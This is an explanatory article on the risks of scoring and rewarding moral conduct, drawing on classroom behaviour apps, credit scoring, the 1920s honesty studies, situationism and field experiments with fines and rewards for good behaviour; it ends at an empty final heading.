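# Risks of AI systems that score and reward human moral conduct

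## What it means to score moral conduct

Moral scoring turns records of a person's acts into a number or grade that other people treat as a judgment of how good or trustworthy that person is, and that has consequences for them. A school app does this on a small scale when it takes points off a pupil for rudeness, and a ride-hailing platform does it on a larger scale when a driver with a low star rating loses work. Psychologists tried to score children's honesty in the 1920s, and lenders, employers and governments have scored people for decades, mostly without artificial intelligence. The subject has become topical because AI systems can now process far more of what people write and do, and because the European Union has banned some forms of social scoring.

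### Four steps from an act to a consequence

In any scoring system, a person or device records acts, a rule or statistical model turns the records into a score, someone reads the score, and a consequence follows. All four steps are present in ClassDojo, a behaviour app whose makers claim that over 95% of American schools from kindergarten to eighth grade have adopted it. Lu, Marcu and colleagues (2021) interviewed 20 teachers about the app for *Coding Bias in the Use of Behavior Management Technologies*. A teacher who notices a pupil working hard, or talking out of turn, taps the pupil's cartoon avatar and picks a behaviour from a list. Each behaviour adds or subtracts up to five points, and the teacher can adjust the value. The points add up to a personal behaviour score (*Digitally tracking student behaviour in the classroom encourages compliance not learning*, The Conversation), and some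 teachers show the class's points on a large screen. The app plays a "ding" for a gain and a harsh "dang" for a loss, and parents can get an immediate notification on their phones.

Scoring can go wrong when teachers record behavior. One teacher of the youngest classes admitted that she overlooked quiet children, who did nothing showy enough for her to record. Others described white colleagues who expected Black pupils to be loud and so watched for it. The scoring rule adds other errors. The same deduction for "being disrespectful" can cover calling a classmate a name or throwing a chair, and a deduction for talking out of turn penalizes a child with ADHD who cannot easily stop. Teachers can also misread the total. They told the interviewers that they had sometimes missed a struggling child because the child's points were perfect. After deducting a point, a teacher may consider the matter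 closed even though the child is acting up because he has not slept or eaten properly.

The study interviewed only twenty teachers, recruited through Reddit, Facebook and word of mouth, so it cannot show how common these errors are. It also did not include classrooms without the app, where teachers presumably have the same prejudices. The interviews are still useful for showing where the errors occur. If a teacher records a point unfairly, the app counts it like any other, and a parent who opens the app sees a category, a time and a total, with nothing about the circumstances.

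### Conduct, character and predicted risk

A tap in ClassDojo records conduct, meaning what a person did, as far as anyone noted it. Character is a person's lasting dispositions, such as honesty or kindness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* sets out the traditional view that these dispositions are stable over time and robust, meaning that they appear across many kinds of situation. On this view, someone who tells her friends the truth but regularly lies to her parents and teachers is not an honest person, though a single lie does not show that someone lacks an honest character. Inferring character from conduct therefore takes many acts from varied settings, and a typical scoring system has acts from only one setting.

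Motive matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* points out that a person who deals honestly only for fear of getting caught does not have the virtue of honesty. This is a problem for any score that carries rewards, because rewards give people of every character a reason to behave well, which makes their good conduct weaker evidence of what they are like. Rewards may also weaken the reasons people already had to behave well, an effect known as crowding out. A landlord may reasonably care only whether the rent arrives, but then he wants a forecast of payment and should not call it a measure of honesty.

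A large share of the scores in use are forecasts of this kind. *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* (Genicot, 2025) describes how a lender builds one. The lender collects data on past borrowers and looks for the combination of characteristics that best separates those who repaid from those who did not. It gives each characteristic a weight, uses the weights to calculate a number for each new applicant, and compares that number with a threshold to decide whether to lend. The number describes how often people with similar characteristics repaid, so it can be high or low even for someone who has never borrowed.

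Even people who have done nothing wrong can be given a risk score. In 1970 the French health ministry designed a system called GAMIN to find children at risk of disability, using doctors' certificates and facts such as the parents' occupation. A flag could lead to compulsory referral to a special education programme, and Genicot recounts that the children of the poorest families were more likely to be flagged. Yet people easily read a risk score as a sign of blame. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, list the labels that predictive scores attach to people, from good credit risks and reliable tenants to "deadbeats, shirkers, menaces".

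### Reputation and formal scores

A moral score is in some ways a new version of the judgements people have always made about their neighbours. *Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation* (Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags, 2024) treats social scores as a form of reputation, since they approximate how trustworthy someone has been in the past. But gossip usually comes from someone the listener knows, with a story attached. It varies with the teller and fades over time, and a person can leave it behind by moving to another town. A formal score is a single figure that is the same for every reader, and it can trigger a penalty without anyone thinking about the case. These differences don't make gossip kinder, since its victims often never hear it and have nobody to appeal to, while a written score at least gives them something definite to dispute.

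Formal scores also differ in what they are based on. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) distinguishes scores that collect other people's opinions, such as eBay ratings, from scores based on measurements, such as how long a worker takes to make a delivery. Uber uses both, combining passengers' star ratings with figures such as a driver's cancellation rate. A blacklist is an official list of people or firms that have broken a legal duty, and it places restrictions on them without assigning them a number. Accounts of China often conflate its blacklists with the points systems of some of its cities.

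### Proxies, gaming and Goodhart's law

No instrument measures kindness directly, so every moral score relies on a proxy, something recorded in place of the quality of interest. A proxy can work well until rewards or penalties depend on it. Suppose a town uses logged volunteer hours to find its helpful residents. Of 100 residents, 20 are helpful and log ten hours a month each, while the other 80 log two. A cut-off of eight hours identifies exactly those 20. The town then offers a free bus pass to anyone who reaches the cut-off, and 40 of the other 80 start logging eight hours while still volunteering for only two. Now 60 people qualify, but only a third of them are the helpful residents. Average logged hours have risen from 3.6 to 6.0, while the amount of help is unchanged.

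The 40 residents are gaming the score by raising it without having more of the quality it is meant to measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the pattern in which a measure stops being a good one once people start aiming at it. According to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), the economist Charles Goodhart first proposed the idea in 1975, after central banks adopted monetary measures as targets and the measures broke down. The paper traces the short form people now usually quote to a 1997 work by Strathern.

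Scoring can also be harmful rather than just useless. If ten of the 40 had been visiting elderly neighbours for two hours a month, unlogged, and stopped so that they had time to sign in, the town would lose 20 hours of help a month while its figures improved. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the useless case weak and the harmful case strong. It proves that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. If very large gaps are not extremely rare, optimizing hard for the measure can damage the goal.

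A field experiment in Kenya measured how much gaming weakens a score. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, recorded the phone use of 1,557 people through a smartphone app. They trained rules to guess traits such as income and intelligence from habits like the number of calls and texts, then offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. A later version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), reports that disclosing the rule cut the performance of a standard score by 23%. The loss was 9.3% for a rule designed to account for how easily people could fake each habit.

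Their model also explains why some people game a rule more than others. Suppose a rule pays 3 shillings for each extra text message, and the trouble of sending *k* extra messages is equivalent to losing ½*ck*² shillings, so each message is more of a nuisance than the last. The person gains most by sending 3/*c* extra messages. Someone with a *c* of 0.5 sends six and someone with a *c* of 1.5 sends two, even if their natural habits are identical. In the experiment, people who described themselves as tech-savvy found it easier to change their behaviour. Such a score therefore partly measures skill at raising it. The 23% is not a forecast for moral scores, because nobody in Kenya was trying to look honest and the weekly payouts were about the size of a small phone loan. But I see no reason why moral proxies would be harder to fake than phone habits.

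Operators often respond by keeping the rule secret. This weakens contestability, a person's power to learn why they got their score, challenge it and get it changed. A driver cannot dispute a rule he has never seen, but showing him the rule also lets him game it. The Kenyan figures indicate that better design reduced this conflict but did not remove it.

### Why people want such systems

The basic argument for scoring conduct is that it helps strangers decide whom to trust. A buyer on eBay can't ask a distant seller's neighbours about him, but she can check a record of his past dealings. The record also gives him a selfish reason to deal fairly, because his future sales depend on it. Cristianini and Scantamburlo cite research on eBay in which top-rated sellers could get about 3% more for the same item. Without such records, much harmless trade between strangers would probably never happen.

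Human judgement is also a poor baseline. All 20 teachers who spoke to Lu and colleagues accepted that they had biases towards pupils, and one said that sometimes you just don't like someone. A teacher without an app has the same dislikes but leaves no record of them. A fixed rule gives the same points for the same recorded act, and a head teacher could check the log to see whether one group of children loses more points than another. The weakness of this argument is that the rule makes the scoring consistent but not the recording, so if the person recording is biased, the scores will reflect that bias.

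Another complaint is that good acts go unrewarded. Courts punish theft, but nobody pays a man for shovelling snow from his neighbour's path. In 2013 the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed that data and reputation systems could regulate society better than top-down rules and inspections, and used ride-hailing as his example. Cristianini and Scantamburlo report that the Dutch city of Enschede invested 36 million euros in an app that rewards people for cycling and walking. Rewards make most sense in cases like this, where the city wants the recorded act itself. Someone who cycles for the points still keeps a car off the road, but it is less clear what is gained when someone says a kind word for the points.

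### What capable AI changes

Older systems needed a clerk, a doctor or a teacher to sort people into fixed categories, and the expense limited how much anyone could score. Language models remove much of that expense. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that two models reliably identified people's political alignment even from conversations that were not explicitly political. Profiling that once took data experts and large training sets now takes a simple prompt. Current models can also handle images and video.

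Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, refused to let the US Department of War use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance. He wrote in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that AI can assemble scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and at massive scale. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) adds that US federal law does not limit what the government can do with commercially available data.

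This changes the first two steps of a scoring system the most. Recording no longer depends on a predefined list of acts, since a model can search years of messages for anything that looks dishonest or unkind. Scoring can improve by taking context into account, since a model with a written account of the incident could tell the thrown chair from the rude name. But it is much harder for a pupil to dispute a model's overall impression of ten years of private messages than a list of point values.

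Many systems that people call "AI scoring" do not use AI to produce the scores. In ClassDojo, teachers tap to enter points. GAMIN used traditional statistics. The American FICO credit score gives 35% of its weight to payment history and 30% to amounts owed, and the best-known Chinese city points systems rely largely on lists of acts and human reporters. These systems provide good evidence about scores and incentives, but weaker evidence about what a capable model would do in the same position.

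### Behaviour, fairness and freedom

Three questions apply to every one of these systems, whether or not it uses AI. One is whether people act better, including when nobody is recording and after the rewards stop, or whether only the record improves. The town with the bus passes would have looked like a success to anyone who checked only the logged hours.

Fairness requires that two people who acted alike get the same score. When errors are unavoidable, it also depends on who bears them and whether those people can get them corrected. A system with high average accuracy can still be unfair if its mistakes fall mostly on one group, as the GAMIN flags fell on poor families.

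The question about freedom is what people give up when someone may be scoring them. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites an earlier warning that language models could make mass surveillance cheaper and produce "chilling effects", in which people censor themselves because they believe they are being watched. People may also come to want the points instead of what the points stood for, which philosophers call value capture. The answers to the three questions can differ. For example, a camera above an honesty box might increase payments and treat every customer alike, but also remove the chance to pay unwatched.

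## Tests of children's honesty in the 1920s

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, and Mark May, a psychologist, tested whether honesty carries over from one setting to another, as the traditional view of character assumes. They gave more than ten thousand American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal at no apparent risk, and found that honesty in one test poorly predicted honesty in another. Psychologists and philosophers have argued ever since about what this implies for the idea of character.

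Fairchild (2006) places the study in a boom in moral teaching. In 1918 an anonymous businessman offered $20,000 for the best method of character education in public schools, and by the end of the 1920s most school systems required pupils to take part in a character education programme. The lessons were based on the idea that a teacher could teach a child to be honest in the classroom and the child would then be honest elsewhere. May doubted that habits transferred so easily. John D. Rockefeller paid for the research, known as the Character Education Inquiry, and its volume on honesty, *Studies in Deceit*, appeared in 1928.

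### Puzzles, answer keys and dimes

The tests had to resemble ordinary school life closely enough that no child became suspicious, and they had to show whether a child had cheated and how much. Hartshorne and May reviewed over thirty existing methods and kept one, which they modified. In this method, a child tries to solve a puzzle with eyes closed, and a run of successes reveals that the child peeped. For one wooden block puzzle, the researchers put the chance of three honest solutions in a row at 1 in 4,096, which is 1 in 16 for each attempt.

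In another test, pupils answered 120 multiple-choice questions on the meanings of words, and the examiners took the papers away and secretly copied every answer. At a later session, the children got their own papers back and marked them with an answer key, while someone from the Inquiry took the teacher's place and left them unsupervised. The examiners then compared each paper with the copy and counted changes that raised the mark as cheating.

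To test for stealing, the examiners handed out boxes of puzzles, each with a dime inside. The dime seemed to belong to a puzzle that the examiner showed the class but never asked anyone to solve. The children dropped their boxes into a large container at the front of the room. Because the examiners had numbered the boxes by seat, they could work out who had kept the money. To test for lying, they asked the children several questions, including whether they had cheated on the other tests.

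The researchers tried giving neighbours slightly different versions of an exam, so that anyone who copied would copy wrong answers. Even with the seating plan, they could rarely be sure who had copied, so they dropped the method. They also admitted that no technique met all ten of their own standards. The planted dime test, for example, broke the standard that examiners should avoid deceiving the child.

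The deceit study involved 10,865 pupils for about four hours each. They came from 23 groups, including a suburb with both very rich and very poor families, an orphanage, several private schools and a crowded city district of recent immigrants. The finished set of tests included 22 opportunities to cheat in classroom work, four in athletic contests, two in party games and one in homework. Few later studies of honesty have covered so many people in so many situations.

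Some of the findings are a reason to be wary of comparing groups on such a score. Hartshorne and May reported that more intelligent children cheated less, and that Black children and the children of southern European immigrants cheated more in class than most white children or those with northern European parents. But a child who already knew 110 of the 120 words could improve only ten answers by cheating, while a child who had recently learned English could improve many more and probably had more reason to worry about the mark, so part of the difference could come from the test. The researchers advised looking into a child's home and circumstances before deciding how much to blame the child.

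### A correlation of about 0.23

A correlation of 1 between two tests means that results on one perfectly predict results on the other, and a correlation of 0 means that one doesn't help predict the other. Krahe reports in *Personality and Social Psychology* that the correlations between the Inquiry's measures of deceit ranged from −0.003 to 0.312. Later writers usually quote an average of about 0.23. At 0.23, one test accounts for about 5% of the variation in another (0.23 squared).

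Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not a single trait. In their doctrine of specificity, a child's conduct depends on the situation, what the child has learned in similar situations, and how well the child understands the implications of different actions. Their *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (1927) describes the Inquiry's tests of moral knowledge. According to Fairchild, the researchers found no specific link between an individual child's moral knowledge and conduct, though a group's standards were associated with its members' conduct. Children in clubs that claimed to teach honesty cheated about as much as other children.

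The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in 1937 that the researchers had decided for the children which acts belonged together. Krahe illustrates this with a child who lies to escape punishment but steals nothing because he has plenty of pocket money. The Inquiry's figures make him look inconsistent, although he may have the same motives each time. Allport also pointed out that a correlation across a sample cannot show how consistent any one child is. If half the children behave the same way everywhere and the other half vary widely, the average correlation will be low and won't accurately describe either half.

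These objections apply equally to a moral score, since whoever writes the scoring rule decides that a lie and a theft count towards the same total. But they do not justify the score, because if the children had consistent motives that did not correspond to the category of honesty, a total for honesty was the wrong summary of them.

### The situationist argument

In 1968, Walter Mischel extended the case against broad traits to personality in general. The view that situations explain more of behaviour than traits do became known as situationism, and the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris later used it to argue against ethical theories based on virtues. *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris, 1998) opens with an experiment in a shopping plaza, where people leaving a phone booth saw a woman drop a folder of papers. Of the 16 who had just found a dime in the coin slot, 14 helped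 her, compared with one of the 25 who had found nothing. Someone who knew only which people had found a dime would have guessed correctly whether they helped in 38 of the 41 cases.

Doris accepts that people have "local" traits, meaning steady habits in narrow kinds of situation, but he doubts that most people have traits like honesty or compassion that persist when circumstances change. He advises against calling anyone a good or bad person based on what they have done. He also argues that people trust character too much. In a standard version of Stanley Milgram's experiments, 65% of participants gave what they believed were 450-volt shocks to a protesting stranger. People who only heard the set-up described predicted that at most 1 or 2% would.

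The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) mentions problems in replicating the phone booth result, although other studies of mood and helping show a similar pattern. It adds that very few psychologists today would accept the strongest situationist claims. Many defenders of virtue reply that Plato and Aristotle thought virtue was rare, so experiments in which most people fail do not refute them. That reply may save the ethical theory, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to score the honesty of a whole population, because most people would lack the virtue being measured.

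### What averaging can do

Psychologists who defended traits replied that behaviour should be measured by combining many tests, because luck on single tests tends to cancel out. In the same way, a whole exam can be quite dependable even though one question is a poor guide to how a pupil will do on another. Seymour Epstein made this argument from the late 1970s, and J. Philippe Rushton and colleagues applied it to the Inquiry's own data on helpfulness. Any one test of helpfulness correlated only about 0.20 with another, but five tests combined correlated about 0.61 with the child's reputation for helpfulness among teachers and classmates.

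The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the gain. If each pair of tests correlates at *r*, the average of *k* tests has a reliability of

*k·r* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*)

Reliability here is the correlation between that average and the average of another *k* similar tests. For nine tests and an *r* of 0.23, the formula gives 2.07 / 2.84, or about 0.73. So the children's average over nine tests would be a fairly good predictor of their average over another nine.

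Predicting a single new act is much harder. The correlation between the average and one further test is the square root of the product of *r* and the reliability, which for nine tests is √(0.23 × 0.73), or about 0.41. As the record grows, its reliability approaches 1 and the correlation approaches √0.23, or about 0.48. It rises no further because a longer record averages out the luck in past acts but not in the next one.

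| Acts in the record | Reliability of the average | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.48 |

Suppose that half of all children cheat on a new test, and that a school splits its pupils into halves by their average on nine earlier tests. If the averages follow a bell curve, about 66 of every 100 children in the better half will be honest on the new test, compared with about 34 in the worse half. With an unlimited number of earlier tests, the figures would be 69 and 31. The score is clearly better than a coin toss, but even then a teacher who treated everyone in the worse half as a cheat would be wrong about nearly a third of them.

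The calculation assumes that every pair of tests correlates equally, that the new act is of the same general kind as the recorded ones, and that the children do not change in the meantime. The Inquiry's correlations ran from about zero to 0.31, so the first assumption is false, and 0.48 is best read as a rough figure for a record of miscellaneous acts. Unlike the children, people with a score to protect usually know that someone is testing their honesty, so their records could be a worse guide.

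### Adding the situation

The 0.48 limit applies to a forecaster who knows only a person's overall average. Someone who also knows the circumstances can predict more accurately. Under the model above, a general tendency towards honesty accounts for 23% of the variation between children on any one test. The remaining 77% comes from luck and from how each child reacts to that kind of test; one boy may peep at every puzzle but never steal money, for example.

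Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 77% consists of reactions that recur whenever the child meets the same kind of test. A long record of the boy's behaviour on puzzles would then capture 61.5% of the variation (23% plus 38.5%), and would correlate at √0.615, or about 0.78, with his behaviour on the next puzzle. Some evidence suggests that reactions do recur in this way. Krahe describes work by Mischel and Philip Peake, who found that friendly and conscientious behaviour was highly stable when the same or similar situations recurred, and much less stable across different ones.

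A forecaster can also use the situation to estimate how many people will give in to a temptation, whoever they are. But these forecasts require knowing the circumstances of each recorded act and of the act to be predicted. A lender has much of that information, because past loans resemble future ones. A general score for trustworthiness combines acts from different settings and drops the details that would have improved the forecast. An AI system that infers traits from people's messages has the same limitation unless it also knows what situation those people will be in.

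### Later evidence on stable honesty

Psychologists no longer seriously dispute that personality is fairly stable over time. Krahe cites studies in which people's trait ratings correlated at 0.70 or more across gaps of up to thirty years, whether they rated themselves or others rated them. But ratings are opinions about a person, and most of this work concerned personality in general rather than honesty.

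Evidence that connects ratings to actual cheating is more mixed. The usual measure is Honesty-Humility, a questionnaire scale that covers traits such as sincerity and the temptation to break rules. *Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 16 studies in which participants could cheat, and found a medium to large link between higher scores and less cheating. But *How often do you cheat?* (2024), an experiment that gave people repeated chances to be dishonest, found no difference in Honesty-Humility between honest and dishonest participants. It suggests that some people may have answered the questionnaire to look good. That would be a much bigger problem if a job depended on the answers. In my view, the larger body of data favours a real link, though a single small experiment can easily miss it. The 2024 experiment also found that some people were honest in every task and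 others cheated in every task, which is more consistency than a strict situationist would expect.

In *Agreement on the Perception of Moral Character* (2014), Erik Helzer and colleagues asked people to rate their own moral character and had friends, family members and acquaintances rate them too. The others' ratings agreed with the person's own, and with one another, better than chance. This counts against the idea that moral character exists only in the observer's mind. It is weaker evidence that the ratings are accurate, since people who know each other can share a mistaken view of someone.

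Many researchers now treat variation as part of a trait. *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being*, a diary study, uses whole trait theory, which defines a trait as the full distribution of a person's momentary states, including its average and spread. A single score records only the average. One employee might be honest in seven out of ten dealings, whether with colleagues or customers, while another is always honest with colleagues but regularly lies to customers. They could have identical scores, but a manager choosing someone to handle refunds would want to know which one regularly lies to customers.

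A character score built from many varied acts could therefore help an employer who hires hundreds of people, since even a correlation of 0.4 can improve their average conduct. It would be a weak basis for deciding whether one particular applicant will steal from the till. A record of how the applicant handled cash in earlier jobs would probably be more useful for that than a much longer record of unrelated good deeds, and "handles cash reliably" would be a safer label than "honest".

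## Field experiments with fines and rewards for good behaviour

A record of conduct can change behaviour once a fine or a reward depends on it. Economists have studied the effects of fines and rewards in field experiments, adding them to ordinary settings, such as a nursery or a blood drive, and recording what people do. Most of the rewards increased the good behaviour or made no clear difference. In a few famous cases people behaved worse, and the usual explanation is crowding out, the weakening of people's own reasons for doing good. None of these experiments used a moral score, so they are evidence only about the last step of scoring, when a fine or reward is attached.

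### Fines for late parents in Haifa

Private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parent came late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten of these centres for 20 weeks. For the first four weeks they only counted late pick-ups. Then six centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents more than ten minutes late. These six dropped the fine without explanation at the start of week 17, and the other four never had one.

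| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine in six centres) | Weeks 17–20 (no fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups doubled in the six fined centres and stayed high for the four weeks after the fine ended. All six had more late pick-ups at the end of the study than at the beginning. The centres had about 34 children each, and roughly nine in ten pick-ups were on time even during the fine.

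Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not rule out either. The first is that the fine gave parents information. The contract did not mention lateness, so a parent who was often late might have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. Parents inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen, and they still knew this after it ended. The second is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. This service was cheap compared with a babysitter, who cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Under this second explanation, the researchers had to assume a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity," to account for lateness staying high after the fine ended.

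Only the explanation about norms involves crowding out. If parents came late only because they had learned that the manager was lenient, they may have been as considerate as before, and a credible threat of harsher consequences might have made them punctual again.

A French town got the opposite result with a different kind of fine. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) studied Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents at its 32 children's leisure centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had included parents in the working group that designed the fine, and it justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The amount rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and in extreme cases the town could exclude the child.

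The French study had no unfined centres for comparison, and the town changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which change worked. Lateness was also rare there from the start, at about 0.6% of pick-ups. But the threat of exclusion fits the information explanation well, because parents had no reason to think a fine was the worst that could happen.

### Payment for new blood donors in Sweden

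The debate about paying people to do good goes back to *The Gift Relationship* (1970), in which the social policy scholar Richard Titmuss argued against paying blood donors. He expected payment to lead to unsafe blood, more waste and fewer opportunities to give freely. Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013) point out in *Incentivizing Blood Donation* that he did not predict a smaller supply of blood, although writers often credit him with that prediction.

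Mellström and Johannesson, in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008), tested whether offering payment makes people less willing to give blood. They studied 262 students in Gothenburg who were not already donors. New donors in Sweden must first have a health examination. The researchers randomly assigned the students to be offered no payment for the examination, 50 kronor (about $7), or 50 kronor that they could either keep or give to a children's cancer charity.

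| Share who agreed to the examination | No payment | 50 kronor | 50 kronor, or the same sum to charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 43% | 33% | 44% |
| Women | 52% | 30% | 53% |
| Men | about a third | about a third | about a third |

Among all students, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The drop among women was statistically significant, but each group had only about 50 women, so the drop amounts to about 11 people. The researchers had not planned to compare men and women, and Niza and colleagues report that larger studies did not find the same pattern. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that payment puts women off giving blood.

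Any student who took the 50 kronor could give it away later, so the simple theory that money destroys the wish to help cannot explain why the charity option reversed the drop in volunteering among women. Mellström and Johannesson think the women cared about how the money would make their good deed look.

### How a reward blurs a good act

Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. People do good because they care about others, because they want the reward and because they want to look good. Onlookers see the act and know the reward, but have to guess the motive. In a simplified version, a volunteer chooses the number of hours *a* that makes this sum as large as possible:

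(*v* + *m·y*)·*a* − *C*(*a*) + *μ*·*E*(*v* | *a*, *y*)

- *v* is how much she cares about helping.
- *y* is the reward per hour, and *m* is how much she values money.
- *C*(*a*) is the cost to her in time and effort.
- *E*(*v* | *a*, *y*) is the onlookers' best guess of how much she cares, given her hours and the reward.
- *μ* is how much their guess matters to her. It is higher when more people can see what she does.

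The full model also subtracts a term for looking greedy. Long hours are a clear sign that a volunteer cares when there is no reward, but a rewarded volunteer may only want the money, so onlookers give her less credit for each hour.

A numerical example shows how this can backfire. Suppose that the cost is ½*a*², and that *v* and *m* vary independently between people, along bell curves of equal width. Each extra hour then raises the onlookers' guess by 1/(1 + *y*²), and the average number of hours is

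average *v* + (average *m*)·*y* + *μ*/(1 + *y*²)

The middle term is the ordinary pull of the reward, and the last term is the pull of reputation, which shrinks as the reward grows. With an average *v* of 2 and an average *m* of 1, the model gives these results:

| Reward per hour | Credit for each extra hour | Average hours if image matters little (*μ* = 1) | Average hours if image matters a lot (*μ* = 4) |
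|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 6.1 | 6.2 |

Where image matters little, every increase in the reward increases volunteering. Where it matters a lot, small rewards reduce volunteering, and only a reward of 4 does better than none. Gneezy and Rustichini found a similar pattern when they paid people 60 shekels to come and answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Those who could earn an extra tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those offered no extra pay, and Mellström and Johannesson note that larger payments improved performance. But answering IQ questions does little to make people look generous, so the small payments may have lowered performance for some reason other than damage to their image.

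The model can also explain the charity result, since a donor who gives the money away shows that she did not come for it. In the Swedish group offered that option, 29 of the 39 students who agreed to the examination gave their payment to the charity. The evidence that people were motivated by wanting to look good is indirect. None of the students who turned down the paid examination wrote that the money had put them off, although people with that motive might not admit it.

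The model applies even when nobody else is watching. Bénabou and Tirole point out that people remember what they did more easily than why they did it, and so judge their own character partly by their past acts. A volunteer who was paid may later be less sure that she is generous.

In this example, the credit column shows that a reward makes good conduct weaker evidence of character. Ten extra hours of volunteering raise the best estimate of how much someone cares by ten points when there is no reward, but by only two points at a reward of 2. Publishing a moral score can weaken this evidence further. In the model, publicity generally encourages good deeds, but if some people care much more than others about their image, onlookers start to suspect that the good deeds are for show.

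### Rewards at real blood drives

Rewards did better in the largest studies of actual donations. *Will There Be Blood?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2012) combines records from nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives with an experiment. Rewards increased donations, and more valuable rewards increased them more. The Red Cross did not have to turn away a larger share of would-be donors as ineligible.

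However, a substantial part of the increase in donors at blood drives with rewards came from people who skipped a nearby drive without them. If a drive attracts 20 extra donors and eight of them would otherwise have given blood in the next town, it has added only 12 donors overall. Anyone who counts good acts at only one site or on one register, including the Chinese cities that award points for volunteering, can mistake acts moved from elsewhere for new ones.

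In a post for the World Bank, Macis summarises a wider review he wrote with the same colleagues. It covered 19 kinds of reward in Switzerland, Italy, the United States and Argentina, from T-shirts and $5 gift cards to a paid day off work, and 18 of them increased blood donations. The exception was a free cholesterol test, which had been among the most popular rewards in earlier surveys. Macis argues that people respond differently to real offers than to hypothetical ones, and that a small gift may feel like thanks where cash feels like payment. He adds that blood drives usually reward donors just for turning up, so they have less reason to lie about their health to get the reward.

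Niza and colleagues were less convinced that rewards increase blood donation. They accepted only randomised experiments and could combine the results of five. The odds of donating were 1.22 times as high with a reward, but the margin of error ran from 0.91 to 1.63. That range allows for a slight fall as well as a large rise, so their conclusion that incentives do not increase donations is too strong. Macis and his colleagues drew on more data, though some of it was observational and some came from their own studies. Rewards probably do increase donations, and valuable ones are more likely to work. In an Argentine experiment described in *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues found that only the higher-value rewards had any effect.

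### Payments for vaccination

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments offered people money to get vaccinated, which led to a new round of studies. *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences* (2023) ruled out even small harmful effects of modest payments on later vaccination, moral attitudes and trust in vaccine providers. *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?* (2023) reviewed a wider set of studies and found little sign that payments backfired, although the gains tended to be short-lived and people's attitudes to vaccines did not change.

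Two newer studies found some harm. *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (Huynh, Jacinto and Huynh, 2025) reports an experiment with 513 vaccine-hesitant adults. About one in seven were willing to have the vaccine without payment but declined when the researchers asked them to consider a payment. Being asked also made people 9 percentage points less likely to think the vaccine was safe, perhaps because they wondered why anyone would need to pay them. This supports the idea that a payment conveys information, as the Haifa fine may have done.

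*Financial Incentives for COVID-19 Vaccination* (Ternovski, Jilke and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with all 41,548 adults in a German city. The payments had no direct effect on vaccination, but people who lived with someone who received one were less likely to get a booster than people in the comparison group. Most trials would miss an effect like this because they follow only the people who get the offer. The German result is harder to dismiss than the hesitant adults' responses to a prompt about payment, because it comes from actual vaccinations, and what people say about rewards has been a poor guide to what they do.

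### When incentives help and when they backfire

Rewards have the best record when they are large enough to matter and people see them as a thank-you. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (2026) sets out the theory behind this, which is that rewards seen as controlling weaken people's own motives, while rewards seen as supportive strengthen them. The theory is hard to test because researchers may be tempted to call a reward controlling only after it has failed.

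Incentives seem most likely to backfire when they are small, when people were already behaving well for other reasons, and when people infer something unwelcome from the size of the fine or payment. It may also matter who gets the money. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025) reports that paying punishers undermined cooperation in laboratory games where some punishers earned a bonus for taking money from other players. The Haifa fines went to the owner of the centre, and the teachers who stayed late got nothing extra.

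### After the incentive ends

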